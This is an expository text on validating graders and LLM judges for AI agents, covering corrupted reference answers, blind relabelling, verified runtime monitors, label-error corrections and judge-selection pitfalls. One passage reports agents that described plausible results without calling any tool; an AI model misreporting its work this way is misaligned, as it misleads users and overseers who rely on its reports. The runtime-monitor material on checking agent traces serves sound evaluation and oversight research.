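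An audit of the task files found stored calls that contradicted their queries. For example, a stored call for a five-day forecast can't be right if the query asks for three days. The software that generated the tasks often filled in the query and the stored calls from separate random draws, so the two could name different products. It also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock", and sometimes stored a fixed placeholder call. The contradictions most often involved the product number (96 tasks), the length of the forecast (91), the set of tools (58) or the date of an appointment (57).

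Gurram rebuilt the references from the queries, with a separate parser for each of 38 query templates. The parsers used values from the task file only when the query didn't include them. For queries about the cheaper of two products, the simulator supplied the prices. Another 146 tasks had no recoverable reference, so Gurram excluded them. For example, some queries used a relative date like "tomorrow" or requested an appointment without naming a doctor or date.

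The choice of reference had a large effect on the scores. The agents' pooled accuracy was 46.8% with the rebuilt references and would have been 27.5% with the original calls. None of 20 other scoring choices that Gurram varied moved it by more than 2.7 points. In the one strong check of the rebuilt references, Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool results and the simulator reproduced them all. This shows that the simulator is reliable, but it doesn't test whether the parsers read the queries correctly. A template covers about 25 tasks on average, so one misreading could affect all the tasks in a template.

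References written by experts can be just as unreliable. In FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a script compares each submitted answer with a stored one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

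| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 2024 estimate concerned an earlier version of the benchmark, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. A likely reason is that a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who only reads the written solution can easily accept the writer's mistake.

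Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Some of that increase probably comes from correct answers that were marked wrong under the old references, though newer models may also have contributed.

Reference answers in physics benchmarks can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They had to correct the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept for their main study.

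### Deriving the verdict again, blind

The first check on a label is for a second person to derive it again without seeing the original label or the grader's output.

Yeadon and colleagues collected labels for 237 numbered solutions that three language models had written to the 79 physics questions. Each solution needed two labels: whether the final answer was right, and which step first asserted something false. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 in five rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then made its own independent labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything.

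The team had tested the labelling rules in a pilot, where six people labelled the same 18 solutions. The table shows how often pairs of people agreed in the pilot and how often the physicists and the models agreed in the main study.

| Question | Pairs of people, pilot | Physicists and models, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
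| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The pilot also improved the rule. The annotators disagreed most about false starts, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it. The final rule allows a solution to abandon an unsuccessful approach but counts any false claim in it as an error. The team also dropped a question about whether each solution was coherent. Annotators had given the same answer 92% of the time, so the question was almost useless.

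Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why the second derivation should be blind. They gave seven language models 82 solutions with wrong final answers and asked for the first false step. When the models were told that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, they flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model with no answer located the first error exactly. In 98 of those cases, the model passed the same solution when it was told the wrong answer was correct. The experiment didn't test people, but they may be misled in a similar way.

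### Requiring the deciding step

Two labellers can agree on "fail" for different reasons. In the physics study, the physicists and the models named the same step in only about half of the cases where both named one. If two labellers name different first errors, at least one of them is wrong, but a comparison of pass-or-fail verdicts would count them as agreeing.

Naming the deciding step can expose a miscount before it changes any verdict. Both labellers will mark trace 3 as a fail, where the check is at step 1 and the refund at step 5. One writes that the refund came four steps after the check, and the other writes five. The verdict is right either way, but the second labeller is in the habit of counting both the first and last steps, which will produce a wrong label on trace 2.

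Someone has to read the reasons, because a specific reason can still be false. Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer presented as the correct one. The rate of flagging rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a particular step in the reasoning, although the study's labels recorded no error there.

### Comparing the labels with a second program

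A person who hasn't seen the grader can write a short program from the rule and run it on the gold traces. Any verdict that differs from the gold label needs an explanation. The program is unlikely to make the mistakes that people make when they read traces while tired, and it can check far more cases than people can.

For the refund rule, the comparison between the grader and the second program can cover every trace of up to six steps. With two orders, A and B, there are five possible steps: a check of A, a check of B, a refund of A, a refund of B and a delivery lookup. These make 19,530 traces (5 + 5² + … + 5⁶). Running both programs on all of them takes very little time and would expose any difference in how they count to three.

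For more complicated rules, a monitor with a mathematical proof of correctness can serve as the second program. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriMon, which checks rules about the order, timing and data of events. The paper proves that VeriMon's verdicts match the formal meaning of the rule, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that mechanically checks proofs written by people. VeriMon handles about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for the established monitor MonPoly, but speed hardly matters for checking gold traces.

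Schneider and colleagues compared VeriMon with two established monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, on random inputs. For each combination of rule size and number of variables, they generated 1,000 rules with four traces each. Both older monitors deviated from the standard meaning of some rules.

MonPoly had two programming errors. It could report a violation at a position beyond the end of the trace, and it mishandled one form of rule that triggered a heavily optimised part of its code.

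DejaVu had three problems, all with rules that compare values. It couldn't parse rules that contained only comparisons. It also gave unexpected verdicts on some rules because it considers only values that have already appeared in the trace, a difference its developers had documented. The third problem appeared with a rule that requires event P with the value 24, but is written to forbid any value equal to 24 for which P is absent. DejaVu reported no violation when that event was missing, because it didn't consider the 24 in the rule.

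The documented difference is best treated as a disagreement about what the rule means. MonPoly's two deviations were plain faults that its developers could fix without changing any rule.

Kekatos, whose earlier work on monitoring agent recordings used rules about approvals, has since used MonPoly to check a new monitor. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans simulated medical evacuations. Its rules include time limits, such as a launch within an hour of the report of an urgent casualty. On 18 hand-written traces with 32 time points, the team's monitor and MonPoly reported violations of the time-and-order rules at the same six points.

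DejaVu reported five of the six violations. The ordinary version of DejaVu can't express time limits, so the team had to give it a weaker rule, and the sixth violation broke only a time limit. Each program's verdict was correct for the rule it was given. A team that recorded only the verdicts could easily mistake the difference for a fault in DejaVu.

The perfect match with MonPoly is good evidence, but only for the situations in those traces. Two of the six clauses never fired because no trace omitted the clearances they require. Both programs therefore reported no violations of those clauses, and neither was tested on detecting one.

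The hand-written traces also failed to expose a defect. One part of the monitor looked up a permission by the destination's category, while another used the partner's name. The relevant hand-written attack involved no permission, so both lookups correctly found nothing. The team then generated random traces, including 33 harmless ones in which the agent had permission to open a data feed, and the monitor refused all 33. Fixing the defect changed no result on the hand-written traces, including the monitor's agreement with MonPoly, so comparing the two programs on those traces could not have revealed it.

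### Changes that must not alter the verdict

Sometimes a labeller can find an inconsistency without knowing which verdict is right. If an irrelevant event is added to a trace, the verdict should stay the same. If it changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Software testers call such requirements metamorphic relations. The refund rule has several:

- Adding a delivery lookup before the first step or after the last must leave the verdict unchanged.
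- Renaming order A to order C throughout must leave it unchanged.
- Replacing an eligibility check with a delivery lookup must never turn a "fail" into a "pass".
- Adding a refund of an order that nobody checked must produce a "fail".
- Adding a check of the right order immediately before every refund must produce a "pass".

The first relation leaves out lookups between the check and the refund because they count towards the three-step limit.

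A team can test its labellers by mixing altered copies in with other traces and changing the customer names so that nobody recognises the original. The same relations apply to the grader and the second program, which can process thousands of altered traces. Kekatos and colleagues used a related idea when they inserted harmless calls at random positions in their generated traces. The harmful and harmless versions differed only in the detail that decided the verdict. After the repair to the permission lookup, their full system separated the two correctly in all 400 generated cases for each of two missions.

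Metamorphic relations are good at catching occasional slips, but they can miss a consistent misreading. Someone who always counts both end steps will give the same verdict before and after a renaming, and satisfy the other four relations too.

### Settling each disagreement

These checks give a team a list of traces on which two labellers disagree or a program's verdict differs from the label. An adjudicator should reread the written rule and the trace, then assign each case to one of three outcomes.

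| Outcome | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wrong | The rule and the trace support the label | Fix the grader and keep the label |
| Label wrong | The rule and the trace support the grader | Correct the label in a new version, with a reason |
| Rule unclear | The text of the rule allows both verdicts | Have the rule's owner decide, then rederive every affected label |

In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect. Gurram compared their majority verdict with that of a rule-based grader on the 85 runs that had a usable reference, and the two agreed on 67. Gurram then checked the other 18 against results recalculated by the simulator. The label was wrong in 16 cases, the grader in none, and two cases were ambiguous. In one of the ambiguous cases, the agent had named a calendar event "All Hands Meeting" when the request was for "All Hands".

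A score of 16 to 0 is somewhat suspect when the grader's designer is also the adjudicator and both the grader and the adjudication rely on the same simulator. But the published details make it more credible. In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. In four, it had correctly refused a request, such as cancelling an event that didn't exist, and the annotators had marked the refusal wrong.

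Gurram still reported the original agreement, a kappa of 0.53, and gave the adjudicated results separately. Changing the 16 labels would have raised agreement from 67 of 85 (79%) to 83 of 85 (98%), even though the grader stayed the same.

A team should never change a label to match the grader without writing down a reason, because every such change raises the grader's score, whether or not the change is right. A team that always deferred to the grader would reach 100% agreement without learning how accurate the grader is. The reason should cite the rule and the deciding step, and it should persuade someone who doesn't know the grader's verdict. For example, a team could justify changing the label on trace 2 by noting that the check at step 1 is three steps before the refund at step 4, but not by noting that the grader is usually right about timing.

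The adjudicator should also apply the reason to similar traces, including those on which the label and the grader agreed. If the reason is sound, it may reveal other traces on which both were wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements leaves these errors in place and biases the measured accuracy.

Hiding who proposed each verdict makes it harder to favour one side. In the physics study, the lead author settled disagreements without knowing whether a label came from the physicists or the models. The lead author still decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, so conclusions about that group depend heavily on one person's judgement.

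Some questions had no single right answer. One, about metal fatigue, required a maximum number of load cycles. The reference assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that used it would have been marked wrong regardless of its reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues removed the question, which is reasonable in a study of reasoning errors. But a shop can't remove an ambiguous type of refund request that its agent will keep receiving, so it has to settle what the rule means.

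### What a shared misreading hides

Blind rederivation and second programs reveal errors only through disagreements. If both labellers and the people who wrote the grader and the second program all count both end steps, all four verdicts on trace 2 will be "fail". Every comparison will show agreement, while the grader keeps flagging refunds that the shop meant to allow.

High agreement among annotators is weak evidence that their labels are correct when they all rely on the same source. Gurram's three annotators were unanimous on 91 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.877. But they had all judged the runs against stored descriptions such as "Event deleted", which contained no results. They couldn't tell from these descriptions whether the agent had really called a tool, so they made the same mistakes.

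Programs can share a source of error in the same way. VeriMon uses MonPoly's code for reading rules and logs, and VeriMon's correctness proof doesn't cover that code. If the code misread a rule, both monitors would check the same wrong rule and agree. The proof also doesn't cover how someone translates an ordinary sentence into a formula. If someone wrote the refund rule as 1 ≤ j − i < 3, a proven monitor would consistently apply the wrong limit.

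Epoch AI describes the same limitation in a set of 68 mathematical problems written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If a problem was translated into Lean incorrectly, passing the check doesn't show that the solution is sound. An AI system translated 18 of the 68. Epoch AI reviewed those translations but warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

The best protection is to ask someone who knows what the rule is for and took no part in the labelling, such as the shop's owner. The owner doesn't need to read the formula or the code. The team can show the owner trace 2 without a label and ask whether the agent should have been allowed to make that refund. It should ask the same about several other traces close to a limit, including some on which all the labellers agreed, because a misreading they share won't appear among the disputed cases.

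## Scoring a grader when the gold labels are uncertain

Gold labels usually contain some errors even after careful checking. Random labelling mistakes can make a good grader look poor, while mistakes that the labeller and the grader share make the grader look better than it is. Reviewing only the traces where the two disagree will miss these shared mistakes.

### The effect of random label errors

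Suppose a grader has run on 4,000 traces, 400 of them faulty. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 95%. The labeller gets 5% of the labels wrong at random, regardless of what the grader does.

| Grader | Label | Truly faulty | Truly clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Faulty | 304 | 9 | 313 |
| Flags | Clean | 16 | 171 | 187 |
| Passes | Faulty | 76 | 171 | 247 |
| Passes | Clean | 4 | 3,249 | 3,253 |

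The labeller marked 560 traces as faulty, and the grader flagged 313 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 55.9%. Its specificity hardly changes, at 94.6% (3,253 of 3,440).

Sensitivity drops so far because clean traces outnumber faulty ones nine to one. A 5% labelling error rate puts 180 clean traces in the "faulty" group and removes only 20 faulty ones. The grader correctly passes 171 of those 180, but each correct pass counts as a missed fault. Even a perfect grader would score only 67.9% (380 of 560), so a team that required 90% sensitivity would reject every grader it tested.

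The error in measured sensitivity depends on how common faults are. With the same grader and the same labeller, measured sensitivity would be 76.3% if half the traces were faulty and 17.1% if 1% were. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) describes the same problem in medicine, where both the new test and the reference often rely on experts who interpret images inconsistently. Without a correction, measured sensitivity and specificity were too low, by amounts that depended on how common the abnormality was and on the experts' kappa.

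### Correcting for a known error rate

A team that knows how often its labels are wrong can calculate the true counts from the labelled ones. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. One is equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen correction with the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, both 0.95 here, in place of the grader's. The labeller marked 14% of all 4,000 traces as faulty, which the correction changes to (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 10%, or 400 traces. Of the 500 traces the grader flagged, the labeller marked 62.6% as faulty, which the correction changes to 64%, or 320 traces. The grader's sensitivity is therefore 320 out of 400, or 80%, which is the correct value.

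The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the team assumed that the labeller wrongly marks 4% of clean traces as faulty, the corrected sensitivity would be 73%, and at 6% it would be 88%. Reporting a single corrected figure is misleading when the labeller's error rate is a guess.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026), which tested software that looks for strokes in head scans, handled uncertain reference labels well. The team kept only the radiologists' consensus, so it couldn't measure how often they disagreed. It recalculated the software's accuracy under nine combinations of assumed sensitivity and specificity for that consensus. It also drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates, discarded those that implied negative counts, and reported how many remained. A team that keeps each labeller's original verdict can base these assumptions on data.

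These corrections also require conditional independence, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) points out. The grader must be just as likely to miss a truly faulty trace whether or not the labeller missed it, and just as likely to flag a truly clean trace whether or not the labeller flagged it.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Most teams would rather fix the labels than adjust the grader's score for label errors, and the disputed traces are the obvious place to start. In the example, the grader and the labeller disagree on 434 traces. Suppose an infallible reviewer re-examines all of them and corrects the labels. The group labelled "faulty" then shrinks to 405 traces, of which the grader flagged 329.

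| Labels used | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True verdicts | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Original labels, random errors | 55.9% | 94.6% |
| Disagreements corrected | 81.2% | 95.2% |
| Disagreements corrected, but the labeller also passes half of the missed faults | 89.2% | 95.3% |

The third row is slightly too high because nobody has re-examined the other 3,566 traces, where the grader and the labeller made the same 13 errors. Both called 9 clean traces faulty and passed 4 faulty ones.

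In the last row, shared errors are more common. Some faults are hard for anyone to see, such as a reply that sounds as if the agent resolved the request when it did nothing. If the labeller passes 40 of the 80 faults that the grader misses, instead of 4, those 40 never reach the reviewer. The grader then appears to catch 329 of 369 faults, and its measured sensitivity is 89.2%, about nine points too high.

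### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It became common in evaluations of DNA-amplification tests for infections. The older method, which these tests were compared against, was to grow the organism in culture. Culture misses some infections, so a better test could appear to produce false positives when it detected them. Researchers used a further test to settle the disagreements, which seemed a fair way to credit the new test for those detections.

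Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was one of the main critics of discrepant analysis in the 1990s. Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) used a typical published example to show that the method could substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. Defenders had claimed that its estimates of specificity had little appreciable bias, and less than those from culture. Hadgu also objected in principle to letting a new test's results help determine who has the disease, as they do in discrepant analysis by deciding which patients get the further test. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually favours the new test.

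The 4,000-trace example supports part of the defence. When errors are independent and the reviewer is perfect, correcting the disagreements brings both figures closer to the truth, and specificity is off by only 0.2 points. But a team can't tell from the disagreements whether the third or fourth row of the table describes its case.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), a draft from the US medical device regulator, advises against calculating sensitivity and specificity from labels revised in this way. According to the draft, resolving only the disagreements gives no valid estimate of either measure, even with a perfect resolver. It can show which method is right more often. In the example, the reviewer sides with the labeller on 247 disputed traces and with the grader on 187, so the grader made 60 more errors. The error totals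 could be 247 for the grader and 187 for the labeller, or 260 and 200, or higher, because traces that both got wrong add equally to each total.

Even that comparison may be wrong if the resolver is imperfect. According to the draft, repeating either of the original tests doesn't help. For a grader, this means that running the same LLM judge again can't settle a dispute.

Researchers still use discrepant analysis. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021) compared a rapid chlamydia test with an established one in Fiji. It used a third test only on samples where the first two disagreed, and took the majority result as final. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review, reports that experts typically don't recommend discrepant analysis because it is biased, and notes proposals to modify it.

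### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

The FDA draft describes a valid alternative in which the team reviews every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. The team uses the sample to estimate how often the grader and the gold label are both wrong when they agree, then applies that rate to all the agreements.

In the version with many shared misses, the grader and the labeller both flag 313 traces and both pass 3,289. It makes sense to review all 313, which shows that nine are clean. Suppose the team also reviews 300 of the 3,289 and finds four faults. At that rate, the 3,289 contain about 44 faults that both missed. The grader caught 320 faults, and the review of disagreements found 40 that it missed, so its estimated sensitivity is 320 / (320 + 40 + 44), or 79%.

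The estimate is no longer biased, but it's imprecise. Finding four faults in 300 traces is consistent with about 12 to 111 hidden faults, which puts sensitivity between 68% and 86%. Reviewing 1,000 traces and finding 12 faults would narrow the range to roughly 75% to 84%. The FDA draft warns that so many retests may be needed that it would have been simpler to use the best method on everything from the start.

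The team should mix the sampled agreements with the disputed traces before the review. A reviewer who receives only disputed traces and sees the original label can infer that the grader gave the opposite label.

### Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

When nobody is reliable enough to act as the final reviewer, one can try to estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone, using a latent-class model. The model treats the true verdict as a hidden variable that explains why the raters tend to agree.

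Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, to estimate the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients. Applied to traces, their method starts with a rough guess at each true verdict, such as the majority vote. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each rater misses faults and raises false alarms. It then recalculates the probability that each trace is faulty, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. One accurate rater can therefore outweigh two careless ones, which can't happen in a simple vote.

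Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if there are two groups of cases with different fault rates. There are six unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the fault rate in each group. For each group, the team counts the traces flagged by both raters, only the first, only the second, and neither. Because these four counts add up to a known total, only three are independent, so two groups provide the six numbers needed. One group would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

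For example, the shop could use two types of request, one with faults in 5% of runs and the other with faults in 20%. If the grader and the labeller made independent errors and were equally accurate on both types, the method would recover the grader's 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity without anyone knowing which labels were right.

The method goes wrong when the raters share errors, because it counts every agreement beyond chance as evidence of the truth. If the labeller passes half of the faults that the grader misses, as before, the calculation gives a sensitivity of 88.9% for the grader and 95.6% for the labeller, when the true figures are 80% and 86%. The result is the same whatever the two fault rates are. The model also fits the data perfectly, because it has six unknowns and six numbers to fit, so there is no warning that the assumption of independent errors has failed.

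Sherwin's correction has the same weakness and would also give 88.9% here, even if the team knew the labeller's overall sensitivity was 86%. Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. With four or more raters, the data provide more numbers than there are unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that some raters share errors, but it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

### Labels drafted by a related model

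Shared errors are a particular concern when a language model has drafted the gold labels and a similar model is the judge. Both may accept an agent's claim that a supervisor approved a refund, or overlook the same missing step. The study by Shi and colleagues was a mild case of this, because GPT-5 was both labeller and judge.

A latent-class model can fail badly when two raters make the same errors. As an extreme case, suppose the drafting model makes exactly the same errors as the judge on the 4,000 traces, and the third rater is a person who is always right. The method will count the 500 traces flagged by both the judge and the drafting model as truly faulty, and give both a perfect score. The person marked only 320 of those 500 as faulty, so the person's estimated sensitivity will be 64%.

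Comparisons between judges can also be unfair when one judge is related to the drafting model. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were often close to the truth, and were strongly biased only when one test's errors closely matched the reference's and the other's didn't. A comparison between a judge from the drafting model's family and one from another company could easily have that pattern, and the bias would favour the related judge.

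The team has to measure how many errors a particular pair of models shares. People can label a random sample of traces without seeing either model's output, and the team can then count the faults that both models missed. Suppose the sample contains 400 faults, of which the judge misses 20% and the drafting model 10%. If the errors were independent, the two models would have about eight missed faults in common. If they have 32 in common, the drafted labels will hide many of the judge's failures.

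Drafting the labels with a model from another company should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, since some faults are hard for every model to detect. The small gain from AICET's majority vote suggests that judges' errors often coincide.

### When several verdicts are defensible

So far, every trace has had one correct verdict, but some questions don't have one, such as whether a reply was "helpful" or a comment "toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. A single rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable under different readings of the instructions. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to choose, and the label doesn't record that they would also have accepted the other.

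Forcing a single label on each item can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 support conversations could reasonably pass or fail on empathy. The labellers and judge A pass all 100, while judge B fails them. On the other 900, A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 10. Measured against the single labels, A scores 95% and B scores 89%. But if both judges return both pass and fail for the 100 borderline conversations when asked for every reasonable answer, B's errors on those conversations disappear, leaving B with 10 errors to A's 50.

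Guerdan and colleagues ask raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. For each answer to each item, they compare the probability that a rater's set includes the answer with the probability that the judge's set does. The judge's error is the average squared difference between these probabilities.

They prove that forced choices generally can't reveal the response sets. Suppose 60% of raters choose "toxic" and 40% choose "not toxic". Every rater might accept only the answer they chose, in which case 60% consider "toxic" reasonable. Or 30% might accept only "toxic", 10% only "not toxic", and 60% both, splitting evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 90% consider "toxic" reasonable. A website that removes comments when at least 75% of raters would accept "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

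The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task under forced choice. Under response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions to allow or suppress comments were 30% less consistent with people's.

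The human ratings behind these results are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues didn't know which other answers the raters would have accepted. They assumed a probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis over a range of values. They based the range on the same probability estimated for the judges, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for judging whether summaries were fluent. The experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

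Some of their remedies require little extra labelling. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice answers and response sets for about 100 items. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If that is impossible, the team can compare the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's instead of reducing each item to a majority label. The best measure of this kind was nearly as good as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Response sets may take people more effort, and the method applies only to questions with a fixed list of answers.

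### When a rule needs a single verdict

There is a good case for giving each trace one adjudicated label when someone has to enforce the rule. A payment must be either allowed or blocked, and customers who make the same request should get the same result. If the gold set accepted both verdicts on a $140 refund split into two $70 payments, a monitor could block one customer's refund and allow another's without being marked wrong. Accepting every reading that a labeller considers reasonable would also remove the pressure to fix an unclear rule.

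Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation, which is compatible with this, is to tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases whenever possible, for example by adding a "Maybe" option with a clear definition. If the instructions settle every such case, a single label loses no information. Guerdan and colleagues also want whoever uses the judge to decide how to treat borderline items. For a refund rule, that person is the shop's owner, who could decide that split payments count as one refund.

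When no perfect reference exists for a medical test, the FDA draft suggests that an expert panel could agree on clinical criteria to serve as one. Researchers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity, but the new test's label must clearly describe the panel's criteria. Likewise, a report on the monitor should state that the monitor's sensitivity depends on the owner's ruling about split refunds, since another shop could reasonably decide the opposite.

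An adjudicated label has a drawback too, because it hides disagreement among careful people. The gold record should therefore include the original verdicts and the date of the ruling. A monitor written before that date may have followed a reading that the old text allowed. Its verdicts on split refunds then show that it needs an update, but counting them as errors under the old rule would be unfair.

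Many rubrics need both approaches. For a single support conversation, the team could use an adjudicated label for whether the agent obtained approval and response sets for whether it showed empathy. The two scores should stay separate, because a judge that allows for different views of empathy may still overlook a missing approval.

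## What a validated grader has not been shown to do

Suppose the shop's grader matches the gold labels and flags planted faults, the gold traces kill its mutants, and an adjudicator has settled the doubtful labels. These results are good evidence about one version of the grader, applied to one kind of trace under one rule. People usually want to conclude more, but researchers have found that several of those further conclusions are often wrong.

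### Other tasks and other agents

JUDGE-BENCH is a collection of 20 datasets that people had already labelled, on subjects ranging from grammar to chatbot safety. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 language models label the same items, using the original instructions where they were available. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.84 for deciding which of two answers followed an instruction better, but −0.24 on one set of safety judgements. Its average kappa across the datasets with categorical labels was 0.28.

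Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the team replaced invalid answers with random ones. Random answers would give a kappa of about 0, so refusals can't fully explain the negative values. Task difficulty doesn't explain all the variation either. On one set of conversations, individual people agreed with the combined human label at a kappa of 0.58, while GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05. The models also agreed more closely with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a concern for anyone grading agents.

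These are old models, but newer ones vary too. In the study by Norman and colleagues, which included judges released in 2026, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. Some of that movement may be noise, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were only 0.006 apart in kappa on average. A judge's performance can differ even between closely related tasks. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that large models could judge generated code about as well as conventional metrics, but their scores for summaries of code correlated weakly or negatively with human scores.

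A grader's passes can also become less reliable when the agent changes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran a much longer test suite on programs that had passed a short one. Programs by weaker models failed the longer suite more often. Part of the reason is that weaker models write more faulty programs, so a larger share of their passes are wrong even if the short suite is no worse at catching faults.

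If the shop wants to use its refund grader on delivery complaints, or replaces the agent, it should label a fresh random sample of the new traces. A few dozen labels are too few to establish that the error rate is low, but they will usually reveal a complete failure.

### Close competitors

Developers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as people. A common measure is Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

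*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) calculated τ between popular automatic evaluators and human votes on Chatbot Arena. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, τ was 0.869 over all models but 0.196 for pairs of models less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval, which is about the size of improvement that recent papers report. This means the evaluator ordered about 93% of all pairs the same way people did, but only about 60% of the close pairs, where guessing would get 50%. For Arena-Hard, another evaluator, τ dropped from 0.773 to 0.207.

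A high overall τ is easy to achieve when the models differ widely. Suppose 20 models fall into five clearly separated groups of four. Of the 190 pairs, 160 compare models from different groups. An evaluator that ranks the groups correctly but orders the models within each one at random will get about 175 pairs right and 15 wrong, for a τ of 0.84. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise points out that adding more varied search systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

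Uncertainty in the human ranking may partly explain the low figures for close pairs. Two similar models can be almost tied in the votes, so their order in the human ranking is uncertain too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability. Even so, a small gain on such an evaluator is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

The remedy is to calculate τ only for pairs as close as the ones that need comparing. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) also recommends checking agreement on individual labels, because a grader can rank systems well and still get many verdicts wrong. Sometimes separating two competitors takes more hand labels than is practical. If about 80% of an agent's runs are clean, reducing the 95% margin on the difference between two versions to two points takes about 3,000 hand-labelled runs from each. Running both versions on the same tasks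 usually reduces that number, but a team with 200 labels should probably report a two-point difference as a tie.

### New versions of the grader

A grader includes everything that affects its verdicts: the model, the prompt, the software that runs the model and the code that reads its answer. Changing any of these makes it a different grader. In Mohammadi's support-desk study, running the same model on newer software was enough to change the judge's recall.

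Many developers expect a newer judge to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table shows how well the two versions' rankings matched and how much of the top 30% changed. The same version gives a somewhat different top 30% when run twice, so the last column shows only the change beyond that.

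| Upgrade | Effect on scores | τ between versions | Top 30% replaced | Beyond a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient throughout | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals get the same score | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

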